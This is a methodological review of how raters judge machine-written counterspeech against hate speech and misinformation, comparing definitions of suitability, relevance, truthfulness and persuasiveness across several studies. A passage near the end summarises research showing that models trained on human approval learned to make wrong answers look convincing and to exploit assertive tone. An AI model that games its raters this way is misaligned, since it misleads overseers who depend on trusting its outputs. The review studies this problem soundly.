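Hong and colleagues define suitability by how a reply is expressed, so a polite, well-phrased comment that agreed with a hateful post could satisfy both parts of their definition without being counterspeech. The same comment would not be adequate under the definition used by Cima and colleagues, which concerns a reply's function. A furious rebuttal might be adequate under that definition but unsuitable under Hong and colleagues' definition.

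Their definitions of relevance are closer, but Hong and colleagues explain relevance as a kind of appropriateness, a word that QCET uses for a different criterion. Cima and colleagues define relevance in relation to the whole thread, but they asked workers only about relevance to the post, and half the workers could not see the thread.

This matters for one reply that Cima and colleagues print. The post was "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha." The reply, from the configuration that was given earlier messages, asked the poster to "please refrain from using derogatory language to refer to its residents", meaning the residents of Saskatchewan, which had presumably come up earlier in the thread. A worker who saw only the post would not know why Saskatchewan was relevant and could reasonably call the reply irrelevant.

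Seeing the context raised relevance scores for all seven configurations but did not consistently raise adequacy scores. This suggests workers distinguished the two criteria to some extent. However, the group with context also rated whether each reply was personalized, which may have drawn their attention to how closely replies fitted the conversation.

### Relevant but unsuitable, suitable but irrelevant

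Hong and colleagues give the clearest evidence that relevance and suitability can differ. They used Llama2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, to answer hateful Reddit comments, and compared three ways of getting it to write replies that would lead to calmer conversations.

For the prompted replies, the researchers asked the model for counterspeech that would keep later comments civil. The model wrote ten candidates for each comment, and the researchers used a classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, to pick the one most likely to have a calm outcome. For the fine-tuned replies, they trained the model further on CONAN, a collection of replies to anti-Muslim hate speech that began with texts by experts from campaign groups. For the reinforcement learning replies, they rewarded the model during training when the classifier predicted a calm outcome.

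The sample contained 50 randomly chosen replies for each method, mixed together. Two graduate assistants, who did not know the source of each reply, answered yes or no for each criterion and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Method | Suitable | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74% | 76% |

Of the 50 prompted replies, 44 were relevant and 25 were suitable, so at least 19 were relevant but unsuitable. Of the fine-tuned replies, 34 were relevant and 40 were suitable, so at least six were suitable but not relevant. Prompting did better on relevance and fine-tuning did better on suitability, so a researcher who measured only one criterion would choose a different method depending on which one it was. The assistants' ratings of likely effectiveness followed the same pattern as suitability.

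With 50 replies per method, the six-point difference in suitability between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could easily be due to chance, but the 30-point difference between fine-tuning and prompting is much harder to explain that way.

Many of the unsuitable replies had the wrong format. Prompted replies sometimes took the form of essays, letters or scripts with several speakers. One answer to an abusive comment about a transgender woman began with a title, then the word "Introduction", then "Hello fellow Redditors". It addressed the right subject and took the right side, but its format didn't suit a comment.

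The assistants also rejected a fine-tuned model's reply to a homophobic insult because it was only a question about what was wrong with the slur, not counterspeech. Another rejected reply, from the model trained by reinforcement learning, was a refusal to discuss an article because the post contained a slur against disabled people. Hong and colleagues give this second reply as an example of one that is too generic and ignores the specific hateful content.

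That last judgement is debatable. The bad reply named the slur, explained whom it hurts and mentioned that the post was about a game preview. One of the good examples told the author of a homophobic taunt to treat everyone with respect and avoid offensive language. That reply would fit almost any online insult. If generic wording is a fault, the good example has more of it. Perhaps the assistants cared more that the bad reply sounded like a chatbot declining a request, but the printed definition of relevance does not cover that.

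### On topic, but is it counterspeech?

Cima and colleagues print examples of failed replies from their Reddit experiment. Several are on topic but don't work as counterspeech. The scores suggested below are illustrative, because the paper doesn't report how the workers rated individual examples.

One user wrote that now was no time for "forgive and forget healing bullshit" after what an administration had done. A fine-tuned configuration replied, "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful." The reply directly addresses the author and the post, so a worker might rate its relevance 4. It might get a 1 as counterspeech because it tells the author that nothing is wrong with the post.

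A reply that says the post needs no reprimand may also be correct. The prompt told the model that the comment was hate speech, but swearing about a government, though toxic, does not attack anyone's identity. A worker who agrees with the reply cannot easily express this on the adequacy scale, which rates how well the reply works as counterspeech. QCET covers the decision to respond separately, under "Appropriateness of System Response Type", which includes whether a system was right to stay silent.

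Another user complained that people had compared an election wave to a "red tide", which kills fish. The reply was "I think it's more about the color than anything else." This is a sensible, relevant point and would read naturally on Reddit, but it doesn't challenge the user's language, so it is hardly counterspeech.

In a third case, a user played on the similarity between the names Obama and Osama, making the two letters that differ stand for an obscenity. The reply was "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'." It repeats the post's key term but makes no sense. Any relevance measure that counts shared words would give it a higher score for the repetition.

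Workers gave all four fine-tuned configurations lower scores than the baseline on both relevance and adequacy, although these examples suggest that the configurations might do well on relevance. Replies from Fine-tuned 1, which produced the reply about hatefulness, scored higher than the baseline's for words shared with the post (0.181 compared with 0.117), but workers rated them less relevant.

One explanation is that shared words are a poor measure of relevance. Another is that workers who disliked a reply as counterspeech also marked it down for relevance. They rated the two statements one after the other, in a few seconds per reply, and "relevant" can also mean "helpful" in ordinary speech. Hong and colleagues' assistants had explicit definitions and gave only yes/no answers, which may have helped them judge the two separately.

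### The form of a moderator's reply

To find out why fine-tuning had lowered the scores, Cima and colleagues looked for signs that a reply was written as a moderator's intervention. They called a reply "unframed" if it had no instruction addressed to "you", no explicit appeal to a norm such as respect, and no imperative opening such as "Please stop". They also counted replies that were shorter than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), were cut off, or copied long passages from the post.

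| Configuration | Unframed | Very short, cut off or copied | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0.8% | 56 |
| Thread | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| Thread and history | 0% | 0.8% | 74 |
| Fine-tuned 1 | 80.5% | 26.6% | 19 |
| Fine-tuned 2 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 12 |
| Fine-tuned 3 | 65.6% | 19.5% | 14 |
| Fine-tuned 4 | 90.6% | 40.6% | 17 |

Thread and history received the same information as Fine-tuned 4 and differed only in its training, so the extra context was not the cause. Fine-tuned 4 wrote unframed replies to 116 of the 128 posts, while Thread and history, which was not fine-tuned, wrote none.

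The main cause was training on counterspeech from MultiCONAN. This training alone made 82.8% of replies unframed, because MultiCONAN's replies tend to argue against a claim without addressing the person who made it. Fine-tuned 1 and 4 also learned from ordinary Reddit conversations, which made their replies sound even less like a moderator's.

Replies from the configurations without fine-tuning were formulaic. About 90% contained at least one stock phrase of moderation, and they resembled one another far more than the fine-tuned replies did. A typical reply to an attack on the Christian god said "Hi there!", acknowledged that the author might have strong feelings about religion, asked for respect and invited constructive dialogue. Workers rated these configurations as the most likely to be AI but gave them the highest scores for adequacy.

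### Did the form cause the higher scores?

Cima and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that workers rewarded this form. Unframed replies received lower adequacy ratings, with a Cliff's delta of −0.44. This measure compares every unframed reply with every framed one:

δ = P(unframed reply scores higher) − P(unframed reply scores lower)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither kind tends to score higher. If there are no ties, −0.44 means the unframed reply scores lower in 72% of pairs and higher in 28%.

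But this comparison also reflects other differences between configurations. About 94 of the 140 rated replies were framed, including all 60 from configurations without fine-tuning. Those 60 were also longer, more polite and less often broken, which could produce a difference of this size even if workers paid no attention to framing.

The other evidence is that the seven configurations' use of the imperative correlates with their average adequacy at 0.93. If this is a rank correlation, ranking the configurations by either measure gives almost the same order, for example with two pairs of neighbours swapped.

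A high correlation is easy to obtain here because the seven configurations fall into two distinct groups. The three without fine-tuning have the highest adequacy scores, with ranks 5, 6 and 7, which average 6. The other four have ranks 1 to 4, which average 2.5. Suppose some feature is always higher in the top three but orders the configurations randomly within each group. Its average rank correlation with adequacy would be 0.75, because the difference between the groups accounts for 21 of the 28 units of squared variation in the ranks. Reply length separates the groups as cleanly as the imperative does.

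Comparing replies from the same configuration removes this problem, because they all come from the same model with the same training. Within a configuration, correlations between features of this kind and adequacy were all between −0.20 and 0.20, so replies that sounded more like a moderator did not score much higher on adequacy.

The form may still matter. The baseline and its two close variants always framed their replies, and 17 of the 20 rated replies from Fine-tuned 4 were unframed, so framing varied little within these configurations. Fine-tuned 2 and 3 had a better mix but only 40 rated replies between them. Cima and colleagues therefore apply their explanation only to the ranking of configurations, not to individual replies.

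There is a good case that the workers judged correctly. A request to stop using insults fits the definition of counterspeech in their instructions almost word for word, since it challenges the insults and asks for respect, while a remark about the colour of a tide does neither. Workers may have liked the moderator's phrases simply because replies with those phrases did what they were supposed to do and many of the others did not.

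An unframed reply can also be good counterspeech, which weakens this defence. The objection that "migrants contribute more to public finances than they take out" would count as unframed because it contains no instruction, appeal to a norm or imperative. MultiCONAN consists largely of arguments like this, which researchers collected as examples of counterspeech. Cima and colleagues note that their measure captures a style of writing and not its function, so it does not support their later description of the 80–90% of replies without a frame as failing to function as counterspeech.

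The measure also misses milder appeals. One user crudely told someone to stop spoiling things for people who took the news differently. A fine-tuned configuration replied that "people can have different opinions and still get along". Cima and colleagues list this reply as unframed, although many readers would recognise it as a call for tolerance. Conversely, a framed reply, such as a moderator's polite reprimand, can be based on a misunderstanding of the post.

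A direct test would keep a reply's content and change only its form. Researchers could show one group of raters the argument about public finances alone and another group the same argument with "Please keep the discussion respectful" in front. A third version could put the same opening before an argument unrelated to the post. If the opening raised adequacy scores as much for the irrelevant argument as for the good one, raters would be rewarding the polite wording regardless of the argument that followed.

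### What "suitable" leaves to the rater

The Reddit experiment by Cima and colleagues appears to contradict the study by Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues found fine-tuned replies much more suitable than prompted ones, but Cima and colleagues found every fine-tuned configuration less adequate than the prompted baseline. Both studies trained small Llama 2 models on counterspeech datasets from the same family.

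Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the conflict. Cima and colleagues asked for a "brief response" from a moderator and got a short paragraph. Hong and colleagues did not ask for brevity and got some essays, so their fine-tuned replies were compared with weaker ones. The fine-tuning data also differed, since two of the four configurations in the Reddit experiment were trained partly on ordinary political arguments.

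The criteria also differ. Raters judging whether a reply's style suits a social media conversation have reason to prefer a short retort, while raters judging whether it is suitable as counterspeech may prefer an obvious attempt to calm things down, even if it sounds formulaic. The two studies' results are compatible only because suitability and adequacy were different criteria.

**Civility** is one thing raters have to judge for themselves. Hong and colleagues list as a good example a fine-tuned model's reply to a user who had claimed that women would probably never be the main audience for video games. The reply told anyone who believed this that "you are living in a fantasy world". This is mild for Reddit, but a moderator who wrote it might receive complaints. Their definition refers to the civil rules of the environment, so a rater has to know or imagine the forum's rules.

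Raters may also differ on how strongly a reply should oppose a hateful post. Some may want it to condemn the post outright, and others may prefer a gentle question that keeps the author talking. Cima and colleagues' wording allows either, because a reply can "address" harmful content without condemning it.

**Fit with the platform** also matters, and it depends partly on who is speaking. The model in the Reddit experiment wrote as a moderator, but the instructions to workers did not mention one. "Please refrain from using derogatory language" sounds normal from a moderator but slightly pompous from a stranger. Workers who imagined different speakers could therefore disagree about the same reply without either being wrong.

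The instructions may also have affected whether workers judged a reply to be counterspeech. Workers read that they would evaluate "a set of counterspeech responses". A worker who took this literally would assume that every reply was counterspeech and rate only how good it was. Calling the texts "replies" would not have implied this.

Suppose a rater gives two replies separate scores for these considerations:

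| Reply | Opposition | Civility | Fit with the platform | Equal weights | Civility counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp retort | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Polite reprimand | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.75 |

The retort scores higher overall if every criterion has equal weight, but the reprimand scores higher if civility counts double. Two raters who weight the criteria differently could therefore agree on every separate score and still disagree about which reply is more suitable. A single adequacy rating doesn't show the separate scores or the weights.

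Howcroft and colleagues found 50 evaluations that combined two or more criteria in one question to raters. They recommend using several items instead, because people weigh the criteria differently. For counterspeech, raters could first decide whether the post needs an answer, then rate separately whether the reply opposes the hostile content, whether it is civil, and whether it would seem normal in that forum coming from a specified kind of speaker. Researchers would still have to choose how much weight to give each part, but they could state the weights and show how the results change under different ones.

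## Truthfulness: sincerity or factual accuracy

Cima and colleagues describe truthful replies as accurate and factual, but the statement they showed workers was "The response is truthful (i.e., honest, sincere)." A reply is accurate if it matches the facts and sincere if the speaker believes it. Someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith is sincere but wrong, and a liar may say something true by accident.

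If a criterion is defined by the question raters answered, truthfulness in the Reddit experiment mainly measures how sincere the replies seemed. This is uncertain because "truthful" alone often means accurate, and hurried workers may have skipped the words in brackets. If some did, the average score mixes sincerity and accuracy in unknown proportions.

### Four meanings

Two further qualities are easy to confuse with accuracy and sincerity.

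| Quality | What to compare the reply with | A question for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The world | Are the factual claims in this reply correct? |
| Faithfulness | A source supplied to the writer | Does the source support every claim in this reply? |
| Sincerity | The speaker's beliefs | Does the speaker mean this? |
| Credibility | The reader's own reaction | Do you believe this? |

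A reply that is faithful to its source can still be inaccurate if the source is wrong. If a language model adds a correct statistic that the source lacks, its reply is unfaithful but can still be accurate. In research on misinformation, "faithfulness" can also mean how accurately a text reflects the reasoning of the model that wrote it, as Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) note in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*.

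Measures of credibility often include ratings of accuracy. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, people rated videos on several pairs of opposites, including "unbelievable–believable" and "inaccurate–accurate", and the researchers combined the answers into one credibility index. The index works as a measure of overall impression, but it cannot show whether viewers judged the facts well, because someone who finds a video believable will naturally call it accurate too.

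### What sincerity means for a machine-written reply

A language model's reply could be called sincere if it matches something inside the model that works like a belief. Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs, and a crowd worker could not inspect them anyway.

Sincerity can also be judged by considering the person who posts the reply. A moderator who agrees with a machine-written draft and posts it under their own name is sincere in the ordinary sense. In the Reddit experiment, though, nobody posted the replies or vouched for them.

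Workers could therefore judge only the tone. One of the replies that Cima and colleagues print invites the recipient to "share your thoughts", and another asks whether there is anything specific they would like to discuss. A person who wrote this would be sincere only if they were willing to read the answer. Nobody was waiting for an answer to these replies, but a worker could still find the invitation warm and rate it as sincere.

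The scores are consistent with this explanation. The replies without fine-tuning seemed the most artificial but scored higher for truthfulness than the others. They should have scored lower if workers had been judging whether a real person meant the words. Seeing the context raised workers' scores on most other criteria, but did not consistently raise their truthfulness scores. This makes sense, because the name of a forum and a summary of the author's comments contain no information about the replier's motives.

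### Replies that separate the meanings

One Reddit user complained that "Elon reinstated Trump but he hasn't used it", meaning Donald Trump's Twitter account. Fine-tuned 1 replied, "I don't think Elon has ever said he would reinstate Trump." But Elon Musk had said in May 2022 that he would lift Trump's ban, and he did so that November. Taken literally, though, the reply only reports what the speaker thinks, and does so modestly. A worker rating sincerity could therefore reasonably give it a 5, while a worker rating accuracy who remembered the news would give it a 1. Cima and colleagues list the reply as factually incorrect but note that their automatic measures do not detect such errors, so the researchers cannot tell how many of the 4,608 replies contain one.

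A reply can also mislead without containing a false claim. Martone and colleagues used a post arguing that people should not enter the country without checks because "even Obama said it!" A language model replied that Barack Obama had expressed concerns about immigration, but had also said that securing the borders was not a complete solution. Both claims are correct, so a rater who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong. But the fact-checker who revised the reply added that Obama said this in 2005, when he was a senator. Without the date, readers might take it for a statement of his policy as president.

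Professional fact-checkers use many verdicts for such cases. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) uses labels such as "Overstated" and "Not the full story". In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) found up to 30 different verdicts in a sample of 60 statements that ABC had checked.

The hostile post may also contain a true claim. Martone and colleagues collected fact-checks of true claims that people could twist to support a hostile conclusion, such as "In the UK, women earn less than men." A reply that called this claim false would be inaccurate, even if it defended women well. An accurate reply would have to accept the claim and dispute the hostile conclusion.

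"Please be respectful" contains no factual claim. A worker asked to rate its accuracy might choose 5 because nothing in it is false, 3 because the question does not apply, or 1 because it offers no facts. This problem would affect much of the Reddit experiment if truthfulness meant accuracy. About 96% of the replies from configurations without fine-tuning appealed to a norm such as respect, compared with about 20% of those from fine-tuned configurations. Some of these appeals include claims that few people would think to check, such as the sweeping claim that name-calling and spreading hate "only serves to divide us".

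If a reply makes *n* factual claims and *s* of them are correct, its accuracy is

A = s / n

which has no value when *n* is zero. Counting such replies as perfect rewards a system for avoiding facts. Suppose two systems each write 100 replies, with at most one factual claim per reply. The first makes 10 claims and gets 9 right, and the second makes 80 and gets 72 right. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first has 99 replies without an error and the second has 92. Researchers can avoid a misleading comparison by reporting how many replies make a factual claim and, separately, how many of those claims are correct.

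### What raters can know without evidence

Workers in the Reddit experiment had less than 25 seconds per reply and no sources. They could notice if a reply contradicted itself or the post. The reply about Musk contradicts the post, but this shows only that one of them is wrong. A worker who did not remember the news would have to guess which, and might favor the reply because it is more polite.

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) describes research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew on how people assess articles. Experienced journalists looked elsewhere for information about the source and for evidence for or against the claims. College students and even history professors paid more attention to the article itself, and their assessments were worse. A rater who sees only a post and a reply has to rely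 on the text in the same way.

Adding a "can't tell" option may not solve this, because people may not use it. When Resnick and colleagues let raters of news articles answer that they did not have enough information, raters did so less than 3% of the time, even in a group that did no research. Raters might choose the option more often in a study of counterspeech, since a two-line reply gives them less information than a news article. Still, asking raters for a link to their evidence is a better way to check whether they have any.

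### Crowd workers as fact-checkers

Crowd workers judge facts better when they have more time and can look things up. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) asked workers to assess 180 statements by politicians that professionals had already checked, 120 from the American website PolitiFact and 60 from ABC. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, one with three levels, one with six, and a slider from 0 to 100. They had to search for evidence and submit a link. The search engine excluded PolitiFact's and ABC's pages so that workers could not copy the verdict.

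Individual workers agreed very little with one another on all three scales (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.066 and 0.131). Averages of ten judgments followed the experts' verdicts better, but only roughly. PolitiFact has six levels, from "true" to "pants on fire" (the most blatant falsehoods), and the workers' averages never differed significantly between neighbouring levels. When the researchers merged the six levels into two, the averages for the truer and falser halves differed clearly on all three scales.

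The crowd was thus fairly good at telling true statements from false ones, but less accurate about those in between. This seriously limits its usefulness for rating counterspeech, where a typical problem may be an overstated benefit or a missing date rather than a fabricated claim.

Soprano and colleagues gave the same 180 statements to another 200 workers. These workers rated overall truthfulness, and also rated seven separate qualities from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", including correctness, completeness (not telling only part of the story) and whether the speaker was generally trustworthy. Alpha was between 0.02 and 0.08. The sample was balanced, but workers agreed with statements more often than they disagreed, so they must have accepted many false ones. Soprano and colleagues suggest that the agreement scale may be partly responsible. The Reddit experiment used the same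 kind of scale.

Workers' ratings of a statement's truth were closely related to their separate ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness. For PolitiFact statements, the average rating of overall truthfulness correlated more strongly with the speaker's trustworthiness (rank correlation 0.60) than with the statement's completeness (0.53) or precision (0.43). Workers may have let their opinion of a politician affect their judgment of the facts, or they may have trusted a speaker less, with good reason, after finding a statement false. If the two judgments are this close after workers have looked for evidence, they are unlikely to be independent when a single question covers both.

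These workers took an average of 85 seconds, including the search, to judge the overall truthfulness of each statement. That is more than three times as long as workers in the Reddit experiment spent on a whole reply.

### Does searching for evidence help?

Resnick and colleagues tested the effect of research by randomly assigning workers to three groups. The first read news articles and rated how misleading they were, from 1 to 7. The second had to search for evidence and paste in the best link before rating the articles. The third reviewed links that the searchers had found, including those chosen most often by liberals and by conservatives.

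Both kinds of research reduced the disagreement between liberal and conservative workers. Searching brought the workers' ratings closest to those of journalists. The average of 16 or more searchers predicted another journalist's rating better than the average of three journalists did. However, the searchers may have been unusually careful, because many more workers dropped out of the search condition or failed its quiz on the instructions. The researchers had to assign 2,185 people to it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 to get 623 in the condition without research.

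Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching can also make people more likely to believe misinformation. In their first experiment, people encouraged to search were 19% more likely (5.7 percentage points) to rate a false or misleading article as true. In another experiment, people rated an article before and after searching. Among those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer in the other direction. The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had more time to appear.

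Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Unreliable websites copy one another's stories and repeat distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for such a phrase finds several pages that seem to confirm the story. In their last experiment, a browser plug-in recorded people's search results. People who saw low-quality results were more likely to believe false articles.

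The two sets of findings could both be true. Resnick and colleagues measured agreement with journalists across all their articles, while the figures from Aslett and colleagues cover only false or misleading ones. Searching could improve judgments of many articles and still make people more likely to believe some false ones. But the topics are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Resnick and colleagues took some of their articles from an earlier study by largely the same researchers who ran the Aslett experiments. Not all experiments on false material show harm, either. In the YouTube study, searching reduced the credibility of misleading videos about COVID-19 from 2.2 to 1.9 among 104 people.

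For counterspeech, the risk probably depends on what raters search for. A rater who types in a phrase from a conspiracy theory may find only sources that support it, while one who looks up a country's official migration figures is much less likely to be misled. Researchers can reduce the risk by supplying reliable sources, but whoever chooses those sources then strongly influences the verdict.

### Confident errors

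Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Workers were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive answers than in the less assertive ones.

This becomes a bigger problem when developers train models on people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people a few minutes to judge each of the models' answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but they were not right more often. People also accepted more of the wrong answers,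 although the researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone.

Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments, so the size of the effects may have changed. But when raters cannot check an answer, training on their ratings still rewards answers that appear right. Researchers who use truthfulness ratings to choose or train a counterspeech system may therefore select for a trustworthy tone.

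Confidence may also affect accuracy and sincerity scores in opposite ways. The words "I don't think" in the reply about Musk could make a reader doubt the claim more but see the speaker as more honest. To test this, researchers could write a confident and a hesitant version of each reply, with either a true or a false claim, and have one group of raters score accuracy and another score sincerity.

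### Checking claims against sources

Anik, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation*, explicitly asked annotators about accuracy. Their system answers false claims about COVID-19, influenza and HIV, using material from health agencies and web searches. Three annotators rated 100 replies and could consult the evidence as they did so. They had to check any links in each reply and write a comment explaining each score.

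| Score | Guideline for factual accuracy, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly inaccurate, with false claims |
| 2 | Some correct facts, but also misleading information |
| 3 | Mostly correct, but without sufficient evidence |
| 4 | Accurate and well supported, with minor inconsistencies |
| 5 | Entirely factual and verified by reliable sources |

These instructions are much more specific than the word "truthful", but the scale still combines accuracy with supporting evidence. Scores of 1 and 2 depend on errors, while a 3 depends partly on missing evidence, so a completely correct reply that cites nothing might get a 3. The annotators' scores differed at first, and they agreed on final scores through discussion.

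Rating a reply against supplied evidence is also strictly a test of faithfulness to that evidence. If the evidence is what the system used to write the reply, an error in it could pass unnoticed, because the reply and the evidence would agree. Checking links gives some protection, and so would a second set of sources that the system had not been given.

Training and reference material seem to make people more consistent. For the same project, annotators with a background in information science checked about 1,000 Reddit posts for health misinformation against authoritative sources. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement between two raters, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. This is far above the crowd's alphas for political statements, although the comparison is rough because the annotators judged different material and answered a simpler yes/no question. They had most trouble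 with satire, ambiguous claims and posts that were partly correct but misleading.

Martone and colleagues wrote 108 hostile posts that combined a false or misleading claim with a stereotype. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered each post three times, once using a fact-checking article, once using reports by campaign groups, and once using both. Twenty-three experts (11 fact-checkers and 12 people from campaign groups) then revised the 324 replies. They checked each reply against its documents and highlighted the passages that supported it, so later readers can trace the information to its source.

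The experts left about 40% of the replies unchanged. They corrected style as well as facts, and removed stock phrases such as "it's important to recognize", so the 60% they changed did not necessarily contain factual errors. Only one expert revised each reply, so the study cannot show how often two experts would have made the same correction.

Crowd workers then rated the revised replies, including on how well each one challenged the factual accuracy of the hostile post. The possible answers were "No attempt made", "Very Poor", "Poor", "Good" and "Very Good". Raters could choose "No attempt made" when a reply did not discuss the facts. If researchers count that answer as the lowest score and average it with the others, they treat a reply that makes no factual argument like one that makes a terrible argument. The ratings measure the strength of the challenge, not whether the reply's own facts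 are correct, which the experts had already checked.

Raters can be more precise if they judge claims separately. Resnick and colleagues describe a Facebook programme in which raters first identified the main factual claim in a news item and then judged whether it was true. For counterspeech, a rater could list every claim in a reply. An invented reply, "Migrants here pay more in tax than they receive, and most of them work in hospitals. Please keep this civil," contains two factual claims and a request. The rater would look for sources on each claim and mark it as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and would mark the request as "no factual claim". If the sources supported the tax claim and contradicted the hospital claim, the ratings would show which one was wrong. A single accuracy score of 3 could mean that one claim was right and the other wrong, that the rater was unsure, or that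 there was nothing to check.

A final question should cover the whole reply, because separate checks would miss the problem with the Obama reply. Resnick and colleagues found in pilot tests that asking how misleading an article was, rather than how true it was, helped people think about its overall effect. They asked separately how much harm misinformation on the topic would do, so that raters would not excuse an error just because the topic was trivial.

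Having experts check the replies takes longer per reply but needs far fewer people. The experts in the study by Martone and colleagues took about eight minutes per reply, including editing. At that rate, one expert could check all 140 rated replies from the Reddit experiment in about 19 hours, and two experts checking them independently would need about 38 hours between them. The crowd workers in the Reddit experiment spent up to about 460 hours in total. Their ratings are still useful for measuring how sincere or credible a reply seems to ordinary readers, as long as they are asked for their impressions.

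## Persuasiveness as predicted by onlookers

For the two persuasiveness statements in the Reddit experiment, workers had to predict how other people would behave after reading the reply. This is harder than saying whether they themselves find a reply sincere. Nobody sent the replies to the people who wrote the toxic comments, so nobody could check the predictions.

### What the two statements ask

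The first statement is that the reply would persuade the post's author "to re-engage in the conversation in a civil manner". This combines two outcomes, since the author has to both return and be civil. Researchers call the return "re-entry", and it can be hateful or non-hateful.

| What the author does after the reply | Comes back? | Civil? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and goes on with the discussion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
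| Posts another insult | Yes | No | No |
| Never writes in the thread again | No | Does not apply | No |
| Deletes the comment without a word | No | Does not apply | No |

Taken literally, the statement counts the author's silence as a failure, just like a second insult. But a moderator may be content if the author stops, and a deleted comment is one of the results counterspeakers hope for.

The chance that the statement is true is a product of two probabilities:

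P(civil return) = P(return) × P(civil, given a return)

A teasing reply might bring back 60% of authors, half of them civil, while a calm reply might bring back 20%, 90% of them civil. The teasing reply should then score higher, because it leads to a civil return in 30% of cases and the calm one in 18%. But it also leads to further abuse in 30% of cases, compared with 2% for the calm one. Some workers may instead read the statement as "if the author comes back, they will be civil", and would then prefer the calm reply because 90% of its returning authors are civil, compared with 50% for the teasing one. An answer of 4 doesn't show which reading a worker had in mind.

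The second statement is that the reply would steer the whole conversation "back to civil discourse". The author's silence can count as success here, since a thread may calm down because its angriest member has left. A reply that drives the author away could therefore deserve a 1 on the first statement and a 5 on the second.

Workers also had little to base this second forecast on, since even the group with context saw only one earlier message from the thread. In reporting their results, Cima and colleagues describe this statement as measuring the ability to persuade bystanders, but it doesn't mention bystanders or their opinions, and a thread can become polite while its silent readers still agree with the hostile post.

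Both statements use "would", which implies that the reply makes a difference. Some authors cool off without any reply, so a careful worker would have to estimate how often authors return civilly after this reply and subtract how often they would have done so anyway, but workers had no figures for either.

In the more cautious 2026 version, Cima and colleagues define their measure as a third party's assessment of how persuasive a reply could be. They add that the ratings cannot show whether the person receiving the reply would behave differently, and that replies of this kind have backfired in a field experiment. In the title, they still write that contextualized counterspeech "can be more persuasive", without the word "perceived".

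### Four questions about persuasion

Researchers in other fields also ask people how persuasive a message is, but not always about the same audience. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of messages about physical activity, and *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* provide three different questions, and the Reddit experiment provides a fourth.

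| Question | Example | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is this message persuasive? | "Was the material convincing?" | What makes an argument good |
| Did it persuade me? | "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke" | Their own mind, before and after |
| Would it persuade people like me? | Whether inactive people of the rater's age would become more active | How similar people react |
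| Would it persuade a hostile stranger? | Whether the toxic post's author would return and be civil | How someone they have never met takes criticism |

One person can give four different answers about how persuasive the same reply is. For example, a reader who already supports immigration might see a reply arguing that migrants pay more in tax than they receive. She may find it convincing, report that it did not change her own views, expect it to sway a few undecided friends, and be certain that the author of the hateful post will sneer at it.

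She has the best information for answering the second question, since it concerns her own mind, but her answer doesn't measure a change in her attitude. A smoker who says that a warning discourages him from smoking may have felt just as discouraged the day before. To measure a change, researchers must ask about his attitude before and after the warning, or compare people who saw it with a randomly chosen group who did not.

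Studies often add together answers to different questions. The physical activity trial summed three ratings, each from 0 to 3, of whether the material was convincing, whether inactive people of the rater's age would become more active, and whether it would help to convince friends and family. A rater who finds the material definitely convincing but doubts that it would work on anyone else gives it 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A rater who answers the first two questions with a mild yes and the third with a no gives it 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The total therefore doesn't show whether raters considered the argument good or expected it to be effective.

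*The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, a study of messages recommending COVID-19 vaccines for children, describes its six-item score as measuring how persuasive a message is to the raters themselves and to other parents. The two items it prints concern only parents in general. One of them is reverse-worded (the message is unlikely to convince a parent), which helps to catch raters who agree with everything.

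There is some evidence that raters distinguish between these questions. The scale in *Can I Influence You?* separates a message's effectiveness, quality and capability to influence people. Messages that cited an expert had the highest overall mean rating (5.00), and appeals to an earlier commitment had the lowest (3.84). These ratings show which messages people think would work, and their belief that experts are convincing may come as much from general ideas about persuasion as from the messages themselves.

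### The eight-item scale

Health researchers call ratings like these perceived message effectiveness. They use the ratings mainly for pretesting, in which a campaign shows several draft advertisements to a sample of people and runs the ones with the highest ratings.

In July 2026, Li, Bae and colleagues used a version of this method to study counterspeech in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*. They asked 550 people to write replies to posts that cast doubt on COVID-19 vaccines. Some wrote alone, and others had help from an AI system while drafting or after finishing a draft. The writers then rated their own replies on eight seven-point scales, each running between a pair of opposites.

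| Impact of the reply | Qualities of the reply |
|---|---|
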